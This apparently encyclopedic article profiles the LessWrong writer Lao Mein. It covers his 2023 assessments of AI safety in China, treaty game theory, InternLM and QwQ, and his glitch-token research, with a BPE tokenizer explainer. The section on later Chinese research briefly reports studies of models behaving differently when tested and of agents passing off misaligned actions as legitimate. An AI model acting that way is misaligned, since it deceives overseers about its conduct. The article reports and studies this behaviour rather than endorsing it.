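# Lao Mein on Chinese AI and Glitch Tokens

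## Who Lao Mein is and what glitch tokens are

Lao Mein is the pseudonym of a writer who has posted on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, since November 2022. He writes from China, and Western readers know him mostly for two short posts from 2023 about why AI safety research had so little presence there. In 2024 he began writing about glitch tokens, which are entries in a language model's vocabulary that make the model behave oddly when they appear in its input.

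Five of the twenty or so posts on his profile matter here:

- 25 April 2023: *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*
- 22 May 2023: *AI Safety in China: Part 2*
- 9 June 2023: *InternLM—China's Best (Unverified)*, on a Chinese language model
- 20 September 2024: *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, where he coins the term "BPE subtoken artifacts"
- 21 September 2024: *Glitch Token Catalog - (Almost) a Full Clear*

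He was still posting in September 2026, often on subjects unrelated to AI, such as anti-cavity bacteria. Among the posts on his two main subjects, the April 2023 post has 254 points from readers' votes, the most of any post on his profile, while the two token posts have 37 and 38.

Lao Mein gives only a few facts about himself. On his profile page, he describes his current work as solo research on glitch tokens and tokenizers, and lists bioinformatics as a specialty. In November 2022, he wrote in *How do I start a programming career in the West?* that he was a bioinformatics engineer in China. The same month, in *Neglected cause: automated fraud detection in academia*, he wrote about image fraud in scientific papers as a researcher who knew how people prepare their figures. So his firsthand knowledge of Chinese science comes from biology. In May 2023, he was still hoping to enter AI safety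 and planned to take some online machine-learning courses before asking anyone for funding.

### LessWrong, effective altruism and the calls for a pause

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that a machine much smarter than people could kill everyone, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a site about clear thinking. It has since become one of the places where people who work on AI safety publish first. Posts appear without peer review, and readers vote them up or down and argue in the comments. Some of the best explanations of glitch tokens came from those comments.

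Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reason to try to do the most good. It began by comparing charities and later took up threats to humanity's survival. Its donors paid for much of the early work on AI safety when few others would, so in many places EA and AI safety arrived together. Lao Mein thought this was a mistake in China, and he makes that complaint throughout both of his posts on the subject.

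Those posts were also a response to a debate that spring. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought this was far too little, and in *Time* magazine he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt. Both proposals raised the question of whether China would stop too. Lao Mein's April post starts with that question. Some people had read a new Chinese guideline on AI as a sign that Beijing might join a treaty, and Yudkowsky had expressed hope that China would support a pause.

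### How a vocabulary comes to exist

A language model computes with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts text into tokens (words, parts of words, or strings of symbols) and gives each one its own number, the token ID. The ID points to a row in a large table. This row, called the token's embedding, is a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. The model receives only these numbers, not the letters. The rows start out random, and the model learns useful values for them during training from the text in which the tokens occur.

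The vocabulary is the fixed list of all tokens. Most developers build it with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Gage devised in 1994 to compress data and Sennrich and colleagues brought to language processing in 2016, according to *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (2024). As *LiteToken* (2026) describes it, BPE starts from an initial vocabulary, counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats the counting and merging.

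A toy text contains "mat" six times, "map" four times and "at" three times. The initial vocabulary is the letters a, m, p and t, with IDs 0 to 3. Merges can't cross word boundaries. In the first count, m followed by a occurs ten times (six in "mat", four in "map"), a followed by t nine times, and a followed by p four times. So "ma" becomes token 4, and the counting starts again.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New token | Token ID |
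|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | m + a | 10 | ma | 4 |
| 2 | ma + t | 6 | mat | 5 |
| 3 | ma + p | 4 | map | 6 |
| 4 | a + t | 3 | at | 7 |

The pair a + t came close to being merged in the first round but wasn't until the fourth. Six of its nine occurrences were inside "mat", so once m and a had merged into "ma", only the three in the word "at" remained.

After the third merge, every "mat" and every "map" in the text is a single token, so "ma" (token 4) no longer occurs anywhere in it. Token 4 stays in the vocabulary because the tokenizer handles new text by replaying the merges in the order it learned them, and it has to form "ma" before it can form "mat". The token would also appear in an unfamiliar word such as "mama", which becomes "ma" twice. But if a model trains only on the toy text, token 4 never appears, so the token's row never acquires a meaning. *LiteToken* calls such leftovers "intermediate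 merge residues".

Each merge takes the next free ID, so a low ID means an early merge, and a longer token always has a higher ID than the pieces it came from. In GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, "Nitrome" has ID 42,066, " TheNitrome" has 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" has 42,090. (The space inside the quotation marks is part of the token, since GPT-2's tokenizer usually attaches a space to the word after it.) Lao Mein later drew conclusions from the size of the gaps between IDs like these. However, an ID reflects only the text used to build the vocabulary and is not direct evidence of the text the model was then trained on.

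Those can be two different texts. A developer usually builds the vocabulary separately, often from a smaller sample, and may reuse one that somebody else built years before. If a model uses the toy vocabulary but its training text never mentions maps, token 6 is as useless to it as token 4, even though "map" was common in the text used to build the vocabulary.

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) offers something close to a natural experiment on how much this mismatch matters in practice. For each of some two dozen open models, Land and Bartolo picked out the 2 per cent of tokens whose embeddings looked least trained. They then gave the model repetitive prompts that would make it produce any normal token, and counted a failure if the probability of the right token stayed below 1 per cent. GPT-NeoX, whose developers used the same collection of text for the vocabulary and for training,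 failed on 10 of 993 tokens. OLMo, which has the same tokenizer but different training text, failed on 178 of 993. Among models with the GPT-2 vocabulary, the two GPT-2 models tested failed on 49 and 67 of 999 tokens, while GPT-J, an independent model that borrowed the vocabulary, failed on 200. The models differ in other ways too, so the mismatch may not account for the whole gap, but the model with the mismatch did worse in both comparisons.

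### SolidGoldMagikarp

The study of glitch tokens began by accident in January 2023, when two researchers at SERI-MATS, a training programme in AI safety, were looking for a way to generate prompts that would force a model to give a chosen output. As Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins (2023) describe in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, they had sorted GPT-2's tokens into clusters by embedding and wanted to know which token lay nearest the middle of each cluster. They expected a token typical of the cluster, but kept getting the same handful of strange strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint".

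A web search explained little, so Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT, which could not repeat the strings. When asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute", and for " TheNitromeFan" it gave "182". An older GPT-3 model, davinci-instruct-beta, responded with evasions ("I can't hear you"), insults, and unrelated words spelled out letter by letter. For the token " guiActiveUn", it answered "You are a banana" about half the time and "You are not a robot" the other half. This variation was also odd because they had set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, where a model should give the same answer every time.

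They then prompted GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens, and it failed on a few thousand. Retesting those with ChatGPT left 374, which they sorted by hand into 133 "truly weird" tokens and 241 "merely confused" ones. The confused ones were mostly fragments of ordinary words. For example, ChatGPT returned "website" when given "bsite". Rumbelow and Watkins acknowledged that the line between the groups was a matter of judgement.

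Their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), has firmer numbers for models that anyone can download. They showed each model three examples of a string followed by its copy, then a fourth string to copy. Of 85 odd tokens, the small version of GPT-2 copied 18 correctly, the largest version (GPT-2 XL) 43, and GPT-J 17. With 100 ordinary English words, the scores were 82, 98 and 100. So the effect in GPT-2 is real, but the XL version copied about half of the odd tokens correctly, and its wrong answers were blander than GPT-3's. Lao Mein experimented on GPT-2 a year and a half later.

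Rumbelow and Watkins offered what they called a possible, partial explanation. OpenAI had built the vocabulary from scraped web pages, and many of the odd strings seemed to come from online shops, game logs and Reddit threads. SolidGoldMagikarp and TheNitromeFan are the usernames of two Reddit users, both active in a group whose members count upwards together, one number per post. If OpenAI then trained the models on a cleaner selection of text, most of this material would have been removed while its tokens remained in the vocabulary, and the models would have had almost no training on them.

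A commenter under the first post explained the mechanism. On the input side, the row for a token that never occurs stays close to its random starting values, so the model receives numbers it has never learned to use. On the output side, training pushes down the probability of every token except the correct next one. For a token that is never correct, this happens at every step, and the model ends up practically unable to produce it. GPT-2 uses the same table for input and output, which mixes the two effects. This may be why the odd tokens lie near the centre of all the embeddings in the small GPT-2 but as far from it as possible in GPT-2 XL, a reversal that Rumbelow and Watkins could not explain.

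The explanation is weakest in assuming that GPT-2's vocabulary was built from one text and the model trained on another. OpenAI's paper on the model mentions no separate text for the vocabulary, and OpenAI has never released the training text. The same commenter reported that 99 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary never occur in OpenWebText, a public recreation of the training text and the nearest substitute for it. That fits the explanation, but a string missing from the recreation could still have been in the original. Leftover merges like "ma" can also produce rare tokens without any mismatch between the texts. Lao Mein came to doubt that exclusion from the training text explained most of the cases.

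In *Glitch Tokens*, LessWrong's index page for the subject, Raemon and CronoDAS define glitch tokens by their symptom, as tokens that cause anomalous output. Land and Bartolo instead name them for their cause, preferring the term "under-trained". The two groups overlap heavily but are not identical, since a model may correctly handle a token that rarely appeared in its training data.

ChatGPT had stopped mishandling the original glitch tokens by 14 February 2023, but later models had glitch tokens too. In *26th January 2025*, Willison (2025) linked to a search for them in the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which responded to the token " Nameeee" as if it were an emoji or a piece of mathematics.

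### Three OpenAI vocabularies

OpenAI has replaced its vocabulary twice since GPT-2, and a statement about tokens in one of the three lists need not hold for another.

| Vocabulary | Size | Models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's | 50,257 tokens | GPT-2 and GPT-3 |
| cl100k_base | about 100,000 tokens | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| o200k_base | about 200,000 tokens | GPT-4o, from May 2024 |

GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens consists of 256 single bytes, 50,000 merges and one end-of-text marker. With more merges, a vocabulary has longer tokens, so the same passage takes fewer of them, and there is more room for languages other than English. But more merges also add tokens for rarer strings. In the open models that Land and Bartolo tested, confirmed under-trained tokens typically made up between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the vocabulary. At that rate, a vocabulary the size of o200k_base would contain between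 200 and 2,000 of them.

Token IDs are also specific to each vocabulary, so 42,090 is " TheNitromeFan" only in GPT-2's. Lao Mein has written about all three vocabularies. He ran his glitch-token experiments on GPT-2, called the Chinese entries in cl100k_base clean, and discussed the Chinese spam in o200k_base.

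## AI safety in China as he described it in 2023

Lao Mein's two posts about China cite almost nothing. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, from April 2023, is a few paragraphs of assertion by somebody who lives there. One commenter disliked it because it made factual claims without citing Chinese newspapers or other outside sources. The complaint is fair, but some of the claims are better founded than others, because Lao Mein had seen some things for himself and guessed at others. Evidence from the three and a half years since then bears on several of the claims.

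### The misread guideline

In the April post, Lao Mein linked to the Chinese "AI guideline" that had raised Western hopes of a treaty, but he didn't name it. It was most likely the draft rules on generative AI that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had released for public comment two weeks earlier, on 11 April. His commenters argued about that agency and its proposed requirements for training data.

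*Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), DigiChina's full English text of the draft, is about content and data. A chatbot's output had to reflect "Socialist Core Values" and could not call for the overthrow of the socialist system. Companies had to submit a security assessment to the regulator before launch, take responsibility for the legality and accuracy of their training data, and collect users' real identities. If a model produced something forbidden, the company had three months to train it not to do so again. Fines ranged from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Nothing in the 21 articles concerns extinction or loss of control over AI, and the one line on international cooperation is about developing the technology.

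So Lao Mein was right on his main point, that the draft was domestic regulation by a government that thought near-term AI might threaten stability. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) likewise found that information control was a central goal of the draft and of two earlier sets of rules, on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media.

But he also called the document a PR statement, one of the feel-good lists that Beijing publishes after international events. That description doesn't fit a text full of legal duties. One commenter asked why a government set on winning would make large models harder to train. According to *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about host Nathan Labenz's two-week visit, the regulator did not let companies launch ChatGPT-style models for roughly six months in 2023 while it wrote the standards. Beijing was willing to slow its own industry,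 though apparently not because it feared human extinction.

The misreading may also have been rarer than the post implies. When a commenter asked where he had seen it, Lao Mein pointed to one article by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had called China an eager partner for negotiation. The commenter, who followed people working on AI governance, had instead seen them hope that strict Chinese rules would make Americans feel less need to rush.

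### What scientists write for Western journals

Lao Mein also warned against reading much into what Chinese researchers publish. He wrote that Chinese scientists know which words get a paper into a Western journal, such as "diversity", "inclusion" and "no conflict of interest". A remark about AI risk in a paper from Peking University might be there for the same reason.

Lao Mein was writing about his own field, biology, when he referred to "our papers". He didn't name any AI paper that included a safety remark to please an editor. His experience is a reason to be careful with such remarks, but it doesn't show that any particular author was insincere.

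Better evidence came eight days after *AI Safety in China: Part 2*. On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Several people working in China signed it, including a dean at Tsinghua University. A commenter asked Lao Mein whether this changed his view of the Chinese establishment, and the thread ends without an answer.

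That autumn Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists, joined other academics in calling for compulsory registration of advanced AI systems, built-in shutdown procedures, and 30 per cent of developers' research budgets to go to safety. Journals don't require their authors to make such proposals. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the concern to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, before it became fashionable. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* follows three Chinese scientists' public comments over the years and finds real engagement, though the details sometimes seem "fuzzy".

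For these few prominent figures, then, politeness toward Western editors is a poor explanation. Lao Mein's narrower point, that a few statements don't show what Chinese scientists in general believe, was true in 2023, and a list of signatures can't refute it.

### Ten to twenty people

In May 2023 Lao Mein's best guess was that 10 to 20 people in China had a job in AI safety, most of them expatriates and most in EA. He put the number doing technical alignment work, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend, at fewer than ten. He seems to have based the first figure on the organisations he knew and on online forums, some of them invitation-only. There he found mostly English posts by expatriates or people outside China that repeated or translated Western ideas. He conceded in the comments that he should look harder for discussions among Chinese people.

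He described two organisations. Anyuan, known in English as Concordia AI, did only field-building, he said. The other was a technical group whose founder was paying for everything himself and could not work out how to get Western non-profit funding. When asked, Lao Mein named the group as CSAGI and its founder as Zhu Xiaohu, who then joined the comments. Zhu was using mathematical logic to study "ontological crises", in which an AI's understanding of the world changes so much that its old goals no longer clearly apply to anything. He said the work was slow because he lacked money and people. The claim about this group is the best confirmed in either post. Lao Mein thought Chinese EAs weren't paying for the work because each side assumed the other would have got in touch if funding were needed.

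His estimate is weak because a search that starts from EA forums will miss a professor with two doctoral students. Chinese safety research sits mainly in universities, according to The Cognitive Revolution, and China has nothing like the American non-profits where much of the Western field began. The same episode takes its figures from Concordia's database of Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI, which lists only a couple a month for 2023. That supports his view that the field was tiny. But a couple of papers a month, with several authors each, is hard to reconcile with fewer than ten technical people, unless most of those people worked on safety alongside something else. His guess may have been about right for full-time jobs, but it was probably too low for the number of people doing some research on the problem.

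### Altruism as a bad brand

Lao Mein used his strongest language about effective altruism (EA). In April he called the concept "foreign and repulsive to the Chinese mindset". In May he called EA a toxic brand and blamed the idea of altruism itself rather than any particular part of the movement. His evidence came mostly from conversations. For example, he had heard Chinese people say it was childishly naive of an American to go to college out of a desire to change the world. In the comments he added that he had been fine living on $12,000 a year and that his whole family had once lived on a fraction of that, and he asked why he should give money to people who were better off than his family had been.

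A commenter who had lived in China until 2015 recognised only some of this. The commenter wrote that China is very large and that many young people there care about equality and want to do good. The magazine *Sanlian Lifeweek* had recently interviewed the commenter about AI safety, and the interview drew more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments. The commenter also thought it unfair to say that Chinese EAs were just hoping a field would come into existence, since EA had been far less mainstream even in America five years earlier.

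The interview was about AI safety, so it is weaker evidence against Lao Mein than it looks. He agreed that Chinese people were receptive to AI safety, and wrote that it seemed less weird there than in the West. He thought EA was spoiling an idea that people there would otherwise consider. The commenter's remarks about young people do contradict him, but they are also based on one person's acquaintances.

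Other commenters questioned what exactly people disliked. Raemon pointed out that EAs themselves think volunteering at a local charity is naive. Lao Mein answered that people look down on donating too, however effective the charity. Some commenters thought the dislike came from fear. In a well-known 2006 case, a man in Nanjing took an injured old woman to hospital, and a court made him pay for her treatment, reasoning that nobody helps a stranger without feeling guilty. Another commenter thought that many families distrusted anyone who advertised their altruism because they remembered being duped by people who claimed to be morally superior.

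If Chinese people despise altruism itself, AI safety has to appeal to self-interest, but if they distrust people who boast of it, an altruist could keep quiet about their motives. Lao Mein's posts don't establish which explanation is right. Under the May post, he said he was planning a detailed article on why altruism is a bad match for China, "with a lot of citations". No such article appears in his list of posts, so his word is still the only support for his claim about a whole culture.

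Someone had proposed translating Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which drew many Western readers to LessWrong, into Chinese. Lao Mein begged people never to do it. He said he couldn't explain to outsiders why Chinese readers would find it so embarrassing, and asked them to trust him. Another commenter replied that a translation already existed and had pretty good reviews. People who choose to review fan fiction aren't typical readers, but their reviews show that at least some Chinese readers liked it.

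### Paying people to do it

Lao Mein had talked to his coworkers about AI risk, and their reaction is the most useful first-hand evidence in the two posts. They didn't deny the problem. The most common answer was that it sounded really interesting and they would consider changing jobs if a company working on it paid well. Then they shrugged and went back to work. He doesn't say how many people he asked, and they presumably worked in bioinformatics rather than AI research.

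He therefore wanted funders to drop the connection with EA and hire Chinese researchers for technical work at high salaries, perhaps in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Well-paid researchers would tell their friends, and the field would gain prestige. The prestige mattered to him even more than the research, because he believed that the Chinese government listens to the leading experts in a field. He thought a respected group of Chinese safety researchers could change official opinion in a way that foreigners could not.

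He also estimated that a competent graduate whom a Western company might hire would cost $30,000 a year or more, the best machine-learning graduates $100,000 or more, and a star researcher probably a few million. He thought ten graduates doing alignment research in Shanghai would do more to build the field than ten expatriates doing field-building in Beijing. He also wanted EA employers to stop asking for assurances that a recruit would never work on making AI more capable, a demand he said Chinese researchers found repugnant.

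The commenter Algon objected that willingness to take a salary is weak evidence of ability. Critics had already complained that field-building in the West attracted people who made no progress on the core problem. The only solution in Lao Mein's plan was to hire talented people. He also had a stake in the plan, since he hoped to join the field and expected to ask for funding.

### What has grown since

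In April 2023 Lao Mein wrote that Chinese EAs had spent more than five years building an AI safety field, that he saw no such field, and that on the current trajectory there still wouldn't be one in five more years. His description went out of date much sooner. By mid-2026 Concordia's database was recording 50 to 60 Chinese safety papers a month, and Labenz puts the output of the United States and other English-speaking countries at between 50 and a few hundred. Better record-keeping could account for part of the rise, and a count of papers doesn't measure their quality, but growth of more than tenfold is too large to dismiss.

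The subjects have changed as well. The Cognitive Revolution's list of papers includes *Evaluation Faking* (2025), on whether models behave differently when they are being tested; *DeceptionBench* (2025), a set of tests for deceptive behaviour; and *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* (2026), interpretability work of the kind Lao Mein had recommended. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes a wave of Chinese studies in which AI agents prioritised finishing a task over safety, or passed off misaligned actions as legitimate.

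Official interest has grown more unevenly. At a summit in France in February 2025, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Its leaders include Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng, all of whom have voiced concern that superhuman AI could be deadly, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, campaigns for an international halt and so has a reason to collect encouraging statements. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), by contrast, thinks the government backed the association mainly to have a place in international discussions, and that growth remained the leadership's immediate priority.

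In 2023 Lao Mein wrote that Chinese experts did not yet think AI risk was a real issue. That is no longer so, though many still don't treat it as urgent. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank has accepted that very advanced AI could escape human control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. The issue has since risen in priority. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that safeguards against loss of control must improve faster, and by September China's AI regulator had flagged the same risk, according to Concordia's *AI Safety in China* newsletter.

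The companies have done less. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, several Chinese developers promised to publish plans for handling severe risks, but by Labenz's account they never did. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* puts the chance that DeepSeek privately runs state-of-the-art tests for dangerous capabilities at less than one in five. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, has published a detailed safety framework that it wrote with Concordia.

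That last example counts against Lao Mein's low opinion of field-building. Concordia, which he had dismissed as doing nothing but field-building, now also rates 47 advanced models for risk and hosts a safety forum at the Shanghai conference. Nobody can say how much of the growth Concordia caused, since ChatGPT's success and the government's interest would have drawn researchers in anyway.

Later events give more support to his view that AI safety needed to be separated from EA. Most of the people doing the work are academics with ordinary careers. Labenz asked a professor who had published widely on AI safety whether colleagues compared their estimates of the chance of doom over lunch. The professor said no and asked whether Americans really did that. But these academics borrow freely from Western safety research. At the launch of a safety hub at Tsinghua in July 2026, speakers named research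 centres in Berkeley and London as their models. There is no evidence either way on whether high pay, which was central to Lao Mein's plan, contributed to the field's growth.

The wider public is harder to judge. In April 2025 a group of American forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers within about two years and may then wipe out humanity. Two mainstream Chinese sites, Sina Finance and The Paper, quickly ran an article about it with every mention of China removed from the timeline. A discussion on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, drew about 155,000 views in a few days. Some users took the forecast seriously, others called it semi-science fiction, and many complained that it was biased against China. Most videos and blog posts about the scenario had fewer than a thousand views. In 2023 Lao Mein had written that Chinese people talk about AI safety,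 think about it briefly and then mostly forget it. The response to *AI 2027* fits that description, but this evidence covers only one forecast and little more than the first few days after its publication.

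## The race with China: treaty prospects and the labs' progress

In April 2023, Lao Mein wrote that China wanted to win the AI race, not settle for parity or second place. A month later, in *AI Safety in China*, he traced this ambition to Chinese people's memory of the Century of Humiliation, roughly the 1840s to the 1940s, when foreign powers repeatedly defeated China and took territory and trading rights from it. He thought a country on its way to becoming the world's largest economy would not accept being second best in a world-changing technology. He concluded that China would sign only a treaty that left it ahead in AI, and that even then Washington might have to add something large, such as forcing Taiwan into reunification.

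If he was right, there was almost nothing to negotiate. A simple freeze would preserve the American lead, and Washington would be very unlikely to sign a treaty that put China ahead. One commenter thought the Taiwan idea especially unrealistic, because America's advantage in AI hardware depends on Taiwan.

### The bargain as a game

He made a sharper argument in the comments, where he asked readers to imagine that they ran China, that the US government sincerely believed advanced AI would lead to ruin, and that all of China's own experts said the West had gone crazy. Lao Mein said he would demand as many concessions as possible, sign the treaty, and continue the research in secret. If the Americans found out, they could hardly respond by restarting programmes they expected to destroy the world. They might even keep sharing their safety research, which China could use to make its own systems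 more capable.

He didn't put this in symbols, but it fits on one line. Suppose Beijing has signed and received its concessions. Let *A* be the advantage it expects from continuing alone, *q* the chance that Washington catches it, and *P* the penalty if that happens. Let *d* be the probability that Beijing's leaders give to their own programme ending in catastrophe, and *L* the loss if it does. Cheating pays when

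*A* > *qP* + *dL*

Lao Mein assumes that nobody can verify compliance (*q* = 0), that Washington's threat to resume is empty (*P* = 0), and that the Chinese experts see no danger (*d* = 0). These assumptions make the right-hand side zero, so any advantage is enough. The table uses invented numbers, with *A* at 10 and *L* at 1,000, to show what happens when the assumptions change.

| Situation | *q* | *P* | *d* | Beijing's net gain from cheating |
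|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lao Mein's case | 0 | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| Inspections, but no credible penalty | 50% | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| Inspections and a credible penalty | 50% | 30 | 0 | −5 |
| No inspections, but Chinese experts see a small risk | 0 | 0 | 2% | −10 |

The concessions don't appear in the inequality because Beijing keeps them whether it complies or cheats. Giving up Taiwan might persuade Beijing to sign, but it wouldn't give Beijing a reason to comply, since Washington couldn't take Taiwan back. Access to advanced chips would work better because Washington could cut it off again, which makes it part of *P*.

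Inspections change nothing unless Washington would act on the results. It could restart its own AI development, but whether it would depends on how much it fears the technology. Restarting would only add to the danger if Washington were certain that advanced AI would kill everyone, whoever built it, but a government that saw a modest risk and also feared coming second might well restart, and Beijing would know that. Washington could also penalise China without building anything, for example through trade sanctions. In *Time*, Yudkowsky had even accepted air strikes on data centres that broke the ban.

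The last row matters most. If Chinese experts come to believe there is even a small risk of catastrophe, cheating can stop being worthwhile even without inspectors. Beijing would also have less reason to demand concessions for signing, since it would want a halt for its own sake. Verification would still be necessary because Beijing would want proof that the Americans had stopped, but the two sides would be trying to reassure each other.

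### Would Beijing really refuse?

One commenter asked why Chinese elites wouldn't respond to a well-reasoned case from an American president, since Lao Mein had written that they think like engineers and take ideas seriously. Lao Mein answered that rational arguments do influence Beijing, but mostly when they come from Chinese experts, and there was no Chinese Yudkowsky. If Beijing had asked America for AI disarmament in 2001, he said, Americans would have suspected manipulation, "a special Chinese brand of crazy", or both. The commenter replied that leaders could judge a ten-minute argument for themselves. Lao Mein didn't think any sane politician would trust such a talk over his own advisers.

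His answer resolves the contradiction but may not fully meet the objection. In a comment on *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, a Westerner who had done business in China wrote that when senior Chinese leaders discuss technical risks in private, they need specialists to explain them less than Western leaders do. If so, the experts are a weaker barrier than Lao Mein thought. Both men were generalising from personal experience, and neither gave an example of Beijing deciding such a question.

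The same critic called the Century of Humiliation a tired trope and pointed instead to the US restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, in place since October 2022. Many Chinese people saw these as an attempt to hold their country back. This explanation is more persuasive because it concerns the technology in question, and Lao Mein had used it himself in April. He had asked whether a scientist would really tell a friend in the Politburo that the Americans wanted a treaty in good faith while they were trying their hardest "to cripple our own AI development". It also leads to a different forecast, because Washington can't change what happened in the nineteenth century but can relax export controls or show that a slowdown binds American companies too.

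Another commenter doubted that Beijing wanted the race at all. The commenter thought the Party expects to win the wider contest with America as long as nobody builds advanced AI, and finds it unacceptable for machines to take the future from the Chinese people. If so, *A* would be smaller, and a worldwide halt might be China's best outcome. But the commenter claimed inside knowledge that nobody can check, and still expected China to do something "more low-key in secret". A reader who had lived in Putin's Russia supported Lao Mein, predicting that the Russian military would keep working in secret even if Moscow enforced a treaty on civilian companies. This suggests how one similar government might behave, but it isn't direct evidence about China.

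Lao Mein also wrote that Beijing was hard to predict and might agree to a disarmament treaty within six months, confiscate private graphics chips to build the next large model, or do both. His example of a strange decision was its failure to import better COVID vaccines before lifting restrictions. If he thinks a treaty within six months is possible, he can't also be sure that China would accept nothing less than first place, so that claim is best read as a guess about Beijing's opening position.

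### Racing, or paying for research

If China will not stop and its experts see no danger, an American may conclude that the United States should win the race. But winning is worth little if nobody knows how to control the resulting AI, and the experts might change their minds. Lao Mein wanted to pay Chinese researchers to work on alignment mainly to change expert opinion, and he thought this urgent because elite opinion takes time to shift.

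*An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, a LessWrong post from July 2024, links to Lao Mein's April post and uses a simulation to try to settle whether America should race. Its author gave each uncertain quantity a range, drew values at random many thousands of times and averaged the results, on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and AI built by an unhurried international project is worth about 1. The average risk of catastrophe was 10 per cent if America won a race and 20 per cent if China did. The first reason the post gives for the higher Chinese figure is that alignment had less traction in China, a claim that presumably draws on Lao Mein's testimony.

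Racing scored 0.754 and leaving the field to China 0.722. The difference is small and depends on the risk figure for China. The post assumes that China would be more careful without a race, which lowers its risk from 20 to 15 per cent. If that five-point reduction and all the other averages stay the same, the ranking reverses once the Chinese risk in a race falls below about 13 per cent, which would take only a modest change of opinion among Chinese researchers.

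The simulation also included a third policy, trying to bring China into the international project. This scored 0.748 with a 10 per cent chance of success, slightly worse than racing, and 0.774 with a 20 per cent chance, the highest score of any policy. The results would therefore favour racing if Lao Mein's pessimism about treaties is right, but persuasion if his hopes for paying Chinese researchers are.

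### InternLM and the shrinking gap

In *InternLM*, Lao Mein summarised a technical report, published two days earlier, on a language model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners. The developers trained the model, which had 104 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on 1.6 trillion tokens. They reported that it came second only to GPT-4 on C-Eval, a set of exam questions in Chinese, and matched GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a similar test in English. A version tuned for programming was about as good as GPT-3.5 on coding tests.

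Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. For InternLM that gives

6 × (104 × 10⁹) × (1.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁴ operations

By the same formula, training GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, took about 3 × 10²³ operations, or a third as many. Lao Mein thought InternLM had reached the level of GPT-3.5 with "similar-ish" computing power and data. From this he inferred that the algorithmic gap between China and America was shrinking, that is, Chinese developers were getting nearly as much ability out of each operation as American ones.

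The evidence was too weak to support that conclusion. OpenAI had not published the computing power behind GPT-3.5, so he couldn't know that the two models had used similar amounts, and one comparison can't show a trend. His gut feeling was also that the developers had tuned the model specifically for standardised tests, above all Chinese ones such as the Gaokao, the university entrance exam, and he noticed that it was consistently bad at mathematics. If they had tuned it this way, its scores would overstate what it could do elsewhere, and it might not have matched GPT-3.5.

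Later figures make the suspicion reasonable but don't prove it for InternLM. *How far behind are open models?* compares open models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones on 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public tests and eight to ten months behind on the eight whose questions are secret. Tuning for public tests would produce that pattern, but so could a difference in subject or difficulty between the two groups of tests.

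Lao Mein wrongly claimed that the developers had put great effort into parallelisation (splitting the training across many chips) to help evade the American chip ban. Two commenters pointed out that the developers' methods were standard. He agreed at once, saying he had been tired and wasn't sure where the thought had come from.

### Chinese that read like English

Lao Mein had a stronger basis for judging a model's Chinese. In November 2024 Alibaba released QwQ, one of the first open models to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. When he read its reasoning in Chinese, he found it "extremely weird". The model wrote 等待一下 where a Chinese person would write 等一下 ("wait a moment"), replacing 等 with 等待, a more literal equivalent of "to wait". It also used 所以 for "so" where he expected 因此. He suspected that Alibaba had trained the model on English reasoning machine-translated into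 Chinese.

Gwern Branwen, a well-known independent writer on AI, doubted it. If Alibaba was joining pieces of reasoning with phrases like "wait" or "no, that's wrong", it could have used the Chinese versions from the start. And if it had only English examples, it didn't need to translate them, because language models readily apply what they learn in one language to another. Perhaps QwQ had learned to reason from English text and was imitating that style in Chinese as literally as possible.

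Lao Mein thought there was about an even chance that the training data included large amounts of machine translation. He had worked in Chinese academia, and his gut feeling was that running a dataset through Google Translate was just what people there would do. In a quick search, he found few collections of reasoning written originally in Chinese, and one of the first results was a machine translation from English. His third idea, which he offered as the funniest, was that training might have rewarded both Chinese text and English-style reasoning until the model combined them.

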